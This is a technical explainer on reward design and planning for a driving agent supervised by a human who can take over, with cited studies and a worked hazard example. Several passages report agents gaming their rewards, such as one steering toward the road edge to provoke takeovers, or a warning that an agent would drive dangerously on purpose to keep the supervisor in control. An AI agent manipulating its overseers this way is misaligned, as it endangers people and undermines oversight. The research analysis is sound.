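The assumption that the agent and supervisor act simultaneously is nearly accurate over a tenth of a second but can be badly wrong over a full second. Suppose the agent decides, with equal probability, either to brake for the next second or to hold speed. In the first tenth of a second, the supervisor cannot tell what the agent has chosen and brakes with probability 0.05. After that, the supervisor relaxes if the car is braking, and otherwise starts braking with probability 0.05 in each further tenth. Over the full second, the supervisor brakes with probability 0.05 if the agent brakes and $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$ if the agent holds speed.

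A simultaneous model with one-second steps can use only one braking probability, the average of about 0.23. It puts the chance that neither brakes at $0.5 \times 0.77 = 0.39$, when the true figure is $0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. It also puts the chance that both brake at 11%, when the true figure is 2.5%. With steps of a tenth of a second and the car's current braking included in the state, multiplying the two action probabilities gives the exact result in this example.

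Short steps solve only half of the problem, because software can read a pedal and change its command in far less than a tenth of a second. Whether the agent acts simultaneously with the human therefore depends on how it is programmed. If the driving policy takes the current pedal position as an input, the agent observes the human's action before choosing its own, and Tan and colleagues' enlarged state is the right model, however short the step.

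Longer planning steps, however, reduce computing time. Bansal and colleagues simulate traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds but plan in steps of one second. Each of two cars has five actions, which gives 25 joint actions per step, so a six-second plan in 0.2-second steps would have $25^{30}$ possible sequences. One-second steps reduce that to $25^6$, about 244 million, which their search can prune. Within each planned second, neither car can respond to the other, although the planner replans every 0.2 seconds.

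A modeller who needs long steps can let the supervisor's probabilities depend on the agent's action, as $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_A)$. This restores the correct joint probabilities in the braking example, but one error remains. If the supervisor brakes halfway through a one-second step, the car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes for half a second, and no single $u$ describes both. Alternatively, the modeller can keep short steps for the traffic and the supervisor while the agent chooses only once a second. The state must then include the agent's current command and the time until its next choice, and the supervisor can interrupt at any tenth of a second.

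## Writing a reward that depends on both actions

The joint action determines the command that reaches the car. It also reveals whether the supervisor had to step in, and how far the supervisor and the agent disagreed. A reward can score all of this:

$$R(s,a_A,a_H) = \sum_u g(u \mid s,a_A,a_H)\big[r(s,u) - c(s,u)\big] - \kappa\, I_H - \delta\, d(a_A,a_H) - e(s,a_H)$$

Here $r$ is the expected score for the results of the command $u$, such as progress or a collision, and $c$ is the penalty for the command itself, such as for discomfort. $I_H$ equals 1 if $a_H$ is a takeover and 0 otherwise, so the intervention penalty $\kappa$ applies only when the supervisor takes over. The disagreement penalty has weight $\delta$ and grows with $d$, the difference between the two commands. It is zero when the supervisor does nothing. The last term, $e$, is the supervisor's effort.

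| Term | What it depends on | Whose interest it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and collisions | both actions, through $u$ | people in the car and, for collisions, other road users |
| Cost of the command | both actions, through $u$ | passengers, or the drivers behind |
| Intervention charge | $a_H$ | the supervisor, and a developer who wants a car that drives alone |
| Disagreement charge | $a_A$ and $a_H$ directly | the supervisor, as a judge of good driving |
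| Supervisor effort | $a_H$ and the supervisor's condition | the supervisor |

The weights set exchange rates between these interests, for instance how many seconds of delay for the passengers are worth one takeover.

### Outcomes, commands and effort

Arrivals and collisions are rare, so designers usually add a smaller reward at every step. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* gives its modelled driver a progress reward that is the product of the distance advanced, a factor for keeping to the lane centre, and an indicator for being on the road. Distance covered off the road therefore earns nothing. If the factors were added instead, a fast car could make up for leaving its lane. Because this is the driver's reward, a two-action model should use it to generate $\pi_H$. The agent's reward may weigh the same outcomes differently.

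With a full switch, $u = a_H$ whenever the supervisor takes over, so every action the agent might have proposed in that step leads to the same progress and collision risk. The outcome terms then give the agent no information about which proposal would have been better.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists 21 papers that penalize steering and four that penalize jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Jerk depends on the current and previous commands, so the state must include the previous command. The modeller must also decide whose command to penalize. If a supervisor brakes hard while the agent is holding speed, the jerk is large. A penalty on the executed command $u$ counts this jerk against the agent, which then has a reason to avoid situations that call for hard braking. A penalty on $a_A$ counts only the agent's proposals, which suits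 a car that will eventually drive alone.

The drivers behind have an interest too. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, added a traffic-disturbance cost to HACO, the method described earlier that trains an agent from human takeovers. They predict the average speed $\bar v_T$ of the following cars over a short interval, assuming the agent's action persists, and compare it with the current average $\bar v_0$:

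$$C = 1 - \exp\big(-(\bar v_T - \bar v_0)\big)$$

As printed, this cost has the wrong sign for braking. If the followers slow down by 1 metre per second, the cost is $1 - e = -1.7$, which is a reward. Setting the cost to the predicted loss of speed, $\max(0, \bar v_0 - \bar v_T)$, would match the stated aim. Huang and colleagues apply the cost only when the car's acceleration first passes a threshold, and they report a disturbance rate of 0.0023, compared with 0.038 for HACO, with similar success in reaching the destination. However, the simulator flags a disturbance when acceleration passes that same threshold, so the result shows that the agent learned to avoid crossing it, but not how much time the drivers behind saved.

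Supervisor effort differs from the intervention charge because watching is work even when $a_H = \varnothing$. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) asked people who had trained driving agents to rate their stress on a scale up to 5, where a lower score means more stress. HACO scored 2.3 and their own method, PVP, scored 4.7. Jittery driving was a typical source of stress, as it makes every moment hard to judge. A reward that counts only takeovers would treat a smooth agent and a jittery one as equal if the supervisor took over equally often. The effort term $e$ can capture the difference if it depends on the car's recent motion, which is part of the state.

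### A charge on the supervisor's action alone

The intervention charge looks like a penalty for bad proposals. If the two parties act strictly simultaneously, though, it cannot favour one proposal over another in the step where it applies. Let $f(s, a_H)$ be any charge that depends on the supervisor's action but not the agent's, and let $R_0$ be the rest of the reward. The expected return from choosing $a_A$ in state $s$ is

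$$Q(s,a_A) = \sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\Big[R_0(s,a_A,a_H) - f(s,a_H) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a_A,a_H)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The charge can move outside the sum:

$$Q(s,a_A) = -F(s) + \sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\Big[R_0(s,a_A,a_H) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a_A,a_H)\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $F(s) = \sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H \mid s)\,f(s,a_H)$. For an intervention charge, $F(s)$ is $\kappa$ times the probability of a takeover in $s$. It has the same value for every $a_A$, so subtracting it cannot change which action is best.

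The charge still affects the agent's choice through $V(s')$, which includes the charges expected later. If holding speed leads to a state where the supervisor intervenes 60% of the time, and braking leads to one where the supervisor intervenes 5% of the time, the charge gives the agent a reason to brake. For a fixed supervisor policy, the modeller could replace the charge with a penalty of $F(s)$ in state $s$, and the optimal agent would be the same. An intervention charge therefore trains the agent to avoid states in which supervisors intervene.

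If the takeover probability is the same in every state and the drive goes on indefinitely, the takeover penalty lowers all values equally and does not affect the agent's choices. If the drive can end, each extra step adds to the expected total penalty, so the penalty favours short drives. If a crash ends the drive, the crash penalty must outweigh the later takeover penalties that the crash avoids.

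Either of two changes to the model removes the limitation. The first is to let the supervisor see the proposal before acting. The takeover probability then becomes $\Pr(I_H = 1 \mid s, a_A)$, and the expected charge differs between proposals. HACO's indicator $I(s, a_A)$ has this form. The second is to add a charge for disagreement between the two commands. Its expected value depends on $a_A$ even if the supervisor never sees the proposal.

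The effect of this limitation depends on the solution method. It is small for a planner with an accurate model and short time steps, because the supervisor reacts to the car's motion a few steps later and the penalty then applies. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a one-second delay reduces the penalty by about 10%. The effect is larger when the planning horizon is short or the steps are long.

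A learner also has to work from individual takeovers rather than their probabilities. The penalty for a takeover is assigned to whatever the agent proposed in that step, even if the supervisor would have taken over anyway. These errors average out over many visits to a state, but takeovers are rare. If the supervisor takes over with probability 0.05 regardless of the proposal and the learner tries each of two proposals 20 times, each proposal has a 36% chance of receiving no penalties at all, so one may look better than the other by luck.

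### Charging for disagreement

Penalties for deviating from an expert's behaviour also appear in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In HACO, Li and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two commands, treating each as a vector of steering and acceleration:

$$d(a_A,a_H) = 1 - \frac{a_A^{\top}a_H}{\lVert a_A\rVert\,\lVert a_H\rVert}$$

The penalty is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. HACO applies it only at the first step of a takeover. The rationale is that the human rejected the action the agent proposed at that step. In an MDP, the state must then record whether the human was already in control.

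The cosine does not depend on the size of the commands. If the agent brakes at a tenth of full force and the supervisor brakes at full force, with no steering from either, the penalty is zero, even though the difference may determine whether the car hits something. If one steers 0.01 to the left and the other 0.01 to the right, with no pedal input, the penalty is 2, the maximum. The formula is also undefined when either command is zero. Penalising the squared distance, $\lVert a_A - a_H\rVert^2$, avoids these problems, but the modeller must choose how to scale steering against acceleration.

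Both formulas can favour an average of the supervisor's commands over the commands themselves. Suppose the supervisor takes over to pass an obstacle, steering left (−0.4) half the time and right (+0.4) the other half, always with acceleration 0.3. If the agent proposes the left-hand command, the cosine penalty is 0 when the supervisor also goes left and 1.28 when the supervisor goes right, for an average of 0.64. If the agent proposes driving straight ahead with the same acceleration, the penalty is always 0.4. The disagreement penalty alone therefore favours driving at the obstacle. Squared distance has the same fault because its average is lowest at the mean of the supervisor's commands. The collision term must be large enough to outweigh this difference, or the state must include the side the supervisor intends to take.

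### Two rewards that failed in HACO

HACO's agent maximises a value learned from human takeovers, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus the expected total of future intervention costs. It receives no progress reward or collision penalty from the simulator. Li and colleagues changed the intervention-cost term and tested the resulting agents, without a human, in driving scenes the agents had not trained on.

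| Intervention cost | Behaviour in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine charge | drives to the destination in most episodes | 0.83 |
| Constant charge of 1 | stays at the starting point | 0.00 |
| None | drives towards the road boundary | 0.00 |

The first result is an average of three runs. Each of the other two comes from a single run, with one human supervising.

Without an intervention cost, the agent learned to make the human drive. The learned value described the agent and human together, so it included the benefit of being rescued. Steering towards the boundary brought a takeover, and the human's actions had high learned values. More generally, if the expected return is $V_{\text{take}}$ after a takeover in the next step and $V_{\text{self}}$ if the agent keeps driving, provoking the takeover pays when

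$$\gamma\,(V_{\text{take}} - V_{\text{self}}) > \text{the expected charge}$$

leaving aside any other difference in reward between the two steps. Early in training, a competent human drives far better than the agent, so the left side is large. In the test there was nobody to take over, and the car left the road.

Whether provoking takeovers is a fault depends on what the model is for. A car with an attentive supervisor on board may be right to hand over when the supervisor is the better driver, provided the reward includes the supervisor's effort. For a car that must later drive alone, the intervention penalty serves to offset the value of human rescues, which will no longer be available.

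The constant penalty failed because human takeovers come late. People need time to notice a fault and move, so the penalty falls on a later action than the one that caused the takeover. Li and colleagues point out that this later action may even be the agent's own correct attempt to escape. Suppose the agent fails to brake for a stopped car, then brakes half a second later, just as the human presses the pedal. The penalty then falls on the braking. After enough of these errors, the agent could not identify how to drive correctly and did not move at all. It had fewer collisions per episode than the full method (0.42 against 0.79), so it would rank higher on collisions alone.

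With the cosine penalty, the agent receives almost no penalty for braking late, because its action points in the same direction as the human's. This removes the false penalty on late braking, but it does not move the penalty to the earlier step, when the agent should have braked. That step's low value has to come from later rewards.

The two failures fit their explanations closely, so chance is unlikely to have caused both. The size of the cosine penalty's advantage is less certain. When Peng and colleagues reran HACO with keyboard control to compare it with PVP, its success rate was only 0.139. That was also a single run, and neither paper separates the effects of the supervisor and the control device from those of the method. The pattern of takeovers also matters. In another of Li and colleagues' single runs, the human took over less often but held control for longer each time, and the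 success rate fell to 0.397.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, address the delay directly. Their method trains a robot arm to insert parts and route cables. When a human takes over, it penalises the last $I$ steps before the takeover, with the largest penalty on the latest:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

Here $t$ is the last step before the takeover, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls how quickly the penalty fades. Only the first few takeovers in an episode incur a penalty, so that the penalties cannot outweigh the reward for completing the task. In tests with parts of the method removed, this penalty made training substantially more efficient, but learning directly from the human's corrections mattered more for final performance.

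In a car, the window should match the supervisor's reaction time. If the supervisor takes a second to respond and there are ten steps per second, a window of three steps misses the fault. A longer window includes the fault but also penalises harmless steps between it and the response. The reward $\tilde r$ does not have the form $R(s,a_A,a_H)$, because a step's score depends on what the supervisor does later. An engineer can apply it to a recorded drive, but a planner that looks up rewards from the current state and actions cannot use it without changes.

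### Fixed penalty, budget or constraint

A modeller who wants fewer interventions can penalize each one, cap their number, or limit how many the agent may cause on average. Tan and colleagues compared all three methods in the video-game setting described earlier. In that setting the agent overrides the human, the reverse of supervised driving. The intervention is therefore the agent's own choice, and the limitation on penalties for $a_H$ does not apply.

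Let $I = 1$ when $a_A \neq a_H$, and 0 otherwise. The fixed penalty charges every intervention:

$$\bar R = R - \lambda I$$

Under the hard budget, only attempts after the allowance $b$ runs out incur a charge:

$$R_b = R - \lambda I\,\mathbf{1}[b = 0]$$

The third method limits the expected number of interventions to $c$:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t I_t\Big] \le c$$

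An algorithm can solve this by treating $\lambda$ as a multiplier that it adjusts during training. Tan and colleagues convert the limit to a rate $c'$ per step, give the agent the reward $R_t + \lambda(c' - I_t)$, and update the multiplier after each step with

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \alpha\,(c' - I_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. With a limit of 10%, each intervention raises $\lambda$ by $0.9\alpha$ and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\alpha$. The two balance when the agent intervenes in one step out of ten.

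The tests used simulated players, including one that repeated its previous action 80% of the time. The fixed penalty did best overall. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it brought a player that made random errors to near-optimal scores while intervening in 21% of steps. However, $\lambda$ has no natural scale, so choosing it requires a good understanding of the other rewards. The budget worked very poorly for the player that repeated actions, because that player took many more steps per game and the budget ran out.

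The learned multiplier removed the need to choose a penalty but did not keep the agent within its intervention limit. The agent still intervened often when the limit was 0, 10% or 20%. Tan and colleagues explain that the method encourages interventions while the rate is below the limit. A penalty should never do that, but the printed update lets $\lambda$ become negative, which would turn the penalty into a reward for intervening. A builder should instead use $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda - \alpha(c' - I_t))$ and check the achieved rate.

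In supervised driving, the supervisor decides when to take over, so the agent cannot guarantee a maximum number of takeovers. To enforce a budget, the car would have to ignore the brake pedal after the last permitted takeover. A test team could end the drive at that point instead, but for a car in use, the remaining options are the fixed penalty and the constraint on the expected number of takeovers.

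In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) use the constraint in this direction in a method called EGPO. The supervisor is a trained policy instead of a person, and it takes over when it would have been unlikely to choose the agent's proposed action. The takeover probability therefore depends directly on $a_A$. Peng and colleagues warn that without a limit, the agent would behave dangerously on purpose to keep the supervisor driving.

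Peng and colleagues found the ordinary multiplier update highly unstable. It responds to the accumulated excess of takeovers, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until the takeover rate falls below the limit, and then overshoots. EGPO adds terms for the current excess and its rate of change, which makes the update a standard PID controller.

Discounting can also weaken a limit on takeovers. EGPO's stated constraint limits the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t I_t$, where $I_t$ now marks a takeover. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a long drive could contain many late takeovers and still satisfy the constraint. EGPO's multiplier update avoids this problem by using the undiscounted count. Tan and colleagues leave out discounting for the same reason.

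A limit may also be impossible to meet. Suppose a nervous supervisor takes over in at least 5% of steps however well the agent drives, and more often at higher speeds. If the limit is 2%, $\lambda$ keeps rising until takeovers outweigh the rest of the reward, and the agent drives very slowly. A multiplier that never settles suggests that the limit is too low for this supervisor.

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, swap the objective and the constraint. Their agent adds a correction $a_r$ to the human's command, so $u = a_H + a_r$, and it learns the smallest corrections that keep the expected return $J$ above a threshold $D$:

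$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_A) > D$$

Since $\lVert a_r\rVert = \lVert u - a_H\rVert$, the objective itself penalizes disagreement between the human's command and the executed one. This discourages an agent from preventing collisions by cancelling every input and keeping the car still. Tan and colleagues object that choosing $D$ requires a deep understanding of the task and the user.

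For a supervised car, the same arrangement would minimise expected takeovers subject to a limit on collisions and a minimum rate of progress. The progress requirement prevents the car from simply staying parked, which a fixed penalty does only if the designer chooses a suitable weight. A required speed and a maximum collision rate are also easier to justify than a figure for how many takeovers are as bad as one crash.

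### Inferring value from takeovers

The outcome terms are hard to design. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of expert reinforcement learning practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own designs suboptimal. Reward-free methods leave these terms out and infer the supervisor's preferences from when they take over and what they do.

In PVP, Peng and colleagues set targets for the action values directly. At each takeover step, the human's action gets a target of +1 and the agent's rejected proposal a target of −1:

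$$J_{\text{takeover}} = \big(Q(s,a_H) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_A) + 1\big)^2$$

At all recorded steps, a second error term pulls the value of the executed action towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the Bellman target without the reward. This spreads values backwards from the takeovers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads in ten steps to a state where the human demonstrated a good action gets a value of about 0.90. PVP depends on this spreading. In simulated driving, its success rate was 0.857, while a single run without the spreading reached 0.220. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help, and one run with it reached 0.755.

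Giving the agent +1 for each step the human drives would be simpler, but it would reward interventions instead of penalising them. In a preliminary experiment with this reward, the agent learned to misbehave so that the human always took control. Giving the rejected proposal an ordinary reward of −1 doesn't work either, because the Bellman equation requires the state that follows an action, and the car never carried out the proposal. Setting the proposal's value directly avoids this problem.

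HACO's learned value works similarly, but its takeover loss only widens the gap between $Q(s,a_H)$ and $Q(s,a_A)$, without setting a target for either. The values of extreme human actions can then keep growing. When Peng and colleagues used this kind of loss in PVP, the success rate in a second driving simulator fell from 0.73 to 0.27, again in a single run.

PVP does not penalize the state in which a takeover happens. If the human steers back from the edge of the road, that recovery has a target of 1, and the steps that led to the edge receive values nearly as high. Only the −1 labels mark faulty actions, so a late takeover can leave the original fault unmarked. PVP does not explicitly correct for the human's delay.

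These methods make assumptions about the supervisor instead of the reward. PVP assumes that the human always demonstrates desirable actions and stays attentive throughout training. It also treats the absence of a takeover as approval, so it would have wrongly counted the distracted driver in San Antonio as approving of the approach to the stationary Honda.

A method called RLIF relaxes the assumption about good demonstrations. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), it gives a negative reward at the start of each takeover and does not require the corrections to be close to optimal. It therefore learns about good driving mainly from when the supervisor intervenes, so the timing of takeovers matters more.

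Even competent corrections are a biased sample of good driving. People supervising HACO usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and Li and colleagues report that the trained agents drove slowly and often gave way at intersections. The agents could learn from the takeovers how to get out of trouble, but much less about how to make progress when nothing was wrong.

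## Solving the problem for a given model of the supervisor

With the transition and reward functions in place, the agent still needs a prediction of what the supervisor will do. Suppose a fixed policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ supplies it. The supervisor's braking is then one more source of chance, like the reaction of the driver behind, and averaging over it removes $a_H$ from both functions:

$$T_{\pi_H}(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_A, a_H)$$

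$$R_{\pi_H}(s, a_A) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, R(s, a_A, a_H)$$

The result, $(S, A_A, T_{\pi_H}, R_{\pi_H}, \gamma)$, is an ordinary MDP, called the single-agent reduction. The agent can now maximise over its own action:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a_A}\Big[R_{\pi_H}(s,a_A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_{\pi_H}(s' \mid s,a_A)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 passes.

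Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, average a user's policy into the transition function in the same way. This averaging requires the supervisor's action probabilities to depend only on the current state. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, point out that when one party follows a fixed Markov policy, the other faces an MDP, but that this no longer holds, at least on the original states, if the first party's choices depend on the past.

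If the supervisor sees the agent's action before acting, we can replace $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ with $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, a_A)$ in both sums and still have an ordinary MDP. *More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly defines an AI assistant's transition dynamics in terms of the human's reaction to the assistant's action, and adds the human's beliefs as a hidden variable.

### What the solution is optimal for

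The solution gives the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get when driving with this particular supervisor. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) note in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that solving the reduced problem is equivalent to computing a best response to the human model. The agent adapts to the supervisor's mistakes without correcting them, so a different pair of policies might do better. The agent may also drive badly with another supervisor or alone.

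Safety figures computed from the reduced problem also depend on the model of the supervisor. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) gives guarantees for a wheelchair steered jointly by a user and an automated controller, assuming that the user follows the strategy obtained beforehand. Similarly, a collision rate of one in a million hours computed for a supervised car applies to the modelled supervisor, and the rate with a real supervisor may differ.

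### Where the supervisor probabilities come from

The quickest way to get $\pi_H$ is to set the probabilities by hand. Two student projects at Delft University of Technology did this for a system that suggests changes between manual and automated driving. Bakos's *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation* assumes that the driver accepts a suggestion with probability 0.8, rejects it with probability 0.1 and does not respond with probability 0.1. The simulation draws each response independently, so an agent that makes three suggestions gets at least one acceptance 99.2% of the time. A sleeping driver would ignore all three, but the model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.001. Bakos also assumes that the driver never initiates a takeover, which rules out the supervisor actions that matter most in a hazard.

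In *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving*, Latoškinas makes acceptance less likely the further the suggested automation level is from the one the driver requested. The printed acceptance probability is $\min(0,\ 0.8 - 0.25d)$, where $d$ is the difference in levels, and this is never above zero. The text describes a falling probability, so the formula should presumably use max instead of min, which gives 0.3 for a two-level difference. Hand-set probabilities suit a first model, provided the modeller varies them and checks where the agent's policy changes.

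The supervisor's action probabilities can be estimated from logged drives instead of guessed. If the model has few states, the probability of braking in a state is estimated as the number of times the supervisor braked there divided by the number of visits to it. For larger state spaces, behaviour cloning trains a classifier to predict the human's action from the state. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) cloned players of a cooperative cooking game from about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout. Some of the clones got stuck repeating one action, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them act at random when this happened. Supervisor logs are harder to learn from because takeovers are rare. If the supervisor acts in one step out of a thousand, a classifier that always predicts "do nothing" is 99.9% accurate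 but useless, because it never predicts a takeover.

The logs also need to include drives in which the supervisor did not take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses a dataset of 20-second clips, each centred on the moment when driver assistance disengaged. Such clips can show how people brake once they take over, but they omit the hazards in which the driver did nothing, so a modeller cannot use them alone to estimate how often people take over. The driver's first input can also come before the disengagement, so a modeller who dates the supervisor's action by the disengagement may place it too late.

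Yang and colleagues reduce the human data needed by starting from a network trained to act nearly optimally and then fitting it to human play. In simulated tests on the cooking game, this produced more realistic human models that also worked in kitchens that were not in the data. The method assumes that people are closer to optimal than to random. For a supervisor, the risk is that the fitted model stays close to optimal wherever data are scarce, as they are for dangerous hazards.

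A simulated driver fills such gaps with a theory of behaviour. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) models a driver who divides attention between the road and an in-car task as effectively as their cognitive limits allow. The model can generate behaviour for a road or a level of automation that no log covers, if the theory holds there. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) shows how to use a simulated driver in training. It starts with a driver policy that covers several types of driver, then trains a second policy in an environment containing that driver to decide when the vehicle should alert them.

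An agent can also learn without an explicit $\pi_H$. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats the user as part of the environment and the user's input as one more sensor reading. The agent learns action values from experience, then executes the sufficiently good action closest to what the user asked for. Twelve people tested the method on a landing game and four on a real quadrotor. The supervisor's policy still affects the outcomes, but the agent samples those outcomes instead of computing them from $\pi_H$, and in a car the samples would include crashes.

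### The hazard example

A problem with three states is small enough to solve by hand and shows how the agent comes to rely on the supervisor. All its numbers are invented. From Clear, the car enters Hazard with probability 0.1 in each step and otherwise stays in Clear. In Hazard, the agent keeps speed or brakes while the supervisor watches or brakes, and the next state is Clear or Crash. From Crash, the car continues as it would from Clear, as if a new drive had begun. The discount factor is 0.9.

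A crash adds a loss of 100, counted in the Hazard step that leads to it. Braking by the agent adds a loss of 2, and braking by the supervisor adds none. Because these are losses rather than rewards, the agent chooses the action with the smaller value.

| Agent | Supervisor | Crash probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps speed | watches | 0.20 | 20 |
| keeps speed | brakes | 0.005 | 0.5 |
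| brakes | watches | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.005 | 2.5 |

Let the supervisor brake in Hazard with probability $p$. Averaging over the supervisor gives the expected loss of each agent action:

$$\ell_{\text{keep}} = 0.5p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 19.5p, \qquad \ell_{\text{brake}} = 2.5$$

Clear and Crash have the same future, so the agent's choice in Hazard affects only the loss in that step, and the better action has the smaller $\ell$. At $p = 0.95$, $\ell$ is 1.475 for keeping speed and 2.5 for braking, so the optimal agent keeps its speed and relies on the human. The two losses are equal at $p = 17.5/19.5 \approx 0.897$. At $p = 0.6$, $\ell$ is 8.3 for keeping speed, so the agent should brake.

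For the loss over a whole drive, let $L_C$ and $L_H$ be the expected discounted losses from Clear and Hazard when the agent always makes the same choice:

$$L_C = 0.9\,(0.9\,L_C + 0.1\,L_H), \qquad L_H = \ell + 0.9\,L_C$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $L_C = (0.09/0.109)\,\ell \approx 0.826\,\ell$.

| Agent's choice in Hazard | Supervisor | Loss per hazard | Discounted loss from Clear | Crashes per 1,000 hazards |
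|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps speed | $p = 0.95$ | 1.475 | 1.22 | 14.75 |
| brakes | any $p$ | 2.5 | 2.06 | 5 |
| keeps speed | $p = 0.6$ | 8.3 | 6.85 | 83 |

With the good supervisor, the optimal policy causes nearly three times as many crashes as braking does. It is still optimal because the reward penalises a crash as much as 50 brake applications by the agent and does not penalise braking by the supervisor. Leaving the braking to the supervisor therefore reduces the total penalty, even with the extra crashes.

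### Planning for the wrong supervisor

Suppose the builder plans for a supervisor with $p = 0.95$, but the actual supervisor has $p = 0.6$. The agent keeps speed and loses 6.85 instead of 2.06, an avoidable loss of 4.79. In the opposite case, the agent brakes for a supervisor who would nearly always have done so, and loses 2.06 instead of 1.22, an avoidable loss of 0.84. The avoidable loss from overestimating the supervisor is almost six times that from underestimating them. A builder who thinks the supervisor is one of these two people should rely on the human only if at least 85% sure that $p = 0.95$.

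An error in the estimate of $p$ does no harm if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of 0.897. If the true value is 0.6, an agent that plans for $p = 0.7$ still brakes. This is consistent with a result in *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), where a simulated AI helper was useful even when its beliefs about the human were inaccurate. Near the threshold, the estimate must be more accurate. It takes about 70 recorded hazards for an estimate of 0.95 to lie two standard errors above 0.897.

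Replacing the supervisor's action probabilities with the single most likely action is a particularly bad simplification here. Carroll and colleagues did this with the human models in their planning experiments because planning with random human actions took too much computation. In Hazard, the most likely action is to brake at both $p = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$. A deterministic model sets $p = 1$ for both supervisors and so predicts that keeping speed loses 0.5 per hazard, when the expected loss with the weaker supervisor ($p = 0.6$) is 8.3.

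Optimisation makes such errors worse because the agent seeks out states where the model's predictions are too favourable. Yang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for exploiting a human model's biases. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes how an agent can overfit to a fixed partner model. The agent finds odd actions that happen to improve the model's play but may not help real people.

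Sampling error alone can produce the effect. Suppose there are 100 kinds of hazard, the supervisor brakes with probability 0.85 in each, and the log holds 20 examples of each. The agent should brake in all of them. But in about 40 of the 100 kinds, the supervisor will by chance have braked at least 18 times out of 20, and the agent will keep speed. The agent calculates an expected loss of at most 2.45 per hazard in those kinds, but the true expected loss is 3.43. Using a cautious lower estimate of $p$ for each kind of hazard would prevent most of these errors.

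#### Experiments with a wrong model

Carroll and colleagues measured how much a wrong partner model reduces performance in the cooking game. They split their recordings in two, cloned one human model from each half, trained an agent with one clone and tested it with the other. This agent did much better than agents trained only with copies of themselves, but worse than an agent trained with the test clone. Its advantage over the self-trained agents was smaller with real people, but remained in most kitchens. A planner given the wrong clone sometimes did far worse than one given the right clone, because the two players got stuck.

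Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues simulated a case closer to driving, in which a human who overestimates the danger of fast motorway lanes can override the AI driver but incurs a penalty each time. If the AI wrongly assumes that the human shares its accurate view of the danger, it chooses the fast lanes and the human keeps overriding it. When the penalty was small, the two together did worse than the human's mistaken policy would have done without override penalties.

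#### Guarantees and adaptation

Ghosh and colleagues bound the loss from planning for a supervisor of the wrong type. If the error in the type is at most $\epsilon$, the avoidable loss is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\mathcal{I}\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the rewards and the supervisor's action probabilities change with the type, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a step, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much the supervisor can change the next state. When the supervisor's actions have no effect, the second term is zero, as it should be. However, the bound is too loose to set a safety margin. If the agent plans for $p = 0.95$ when $p$ is actually 0.6, and the crash cost is attached to the Crash state, the bound allows a loss of more than 4,000. The actual loss is below 5, and no policy in the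 example could lose more than 1,000.

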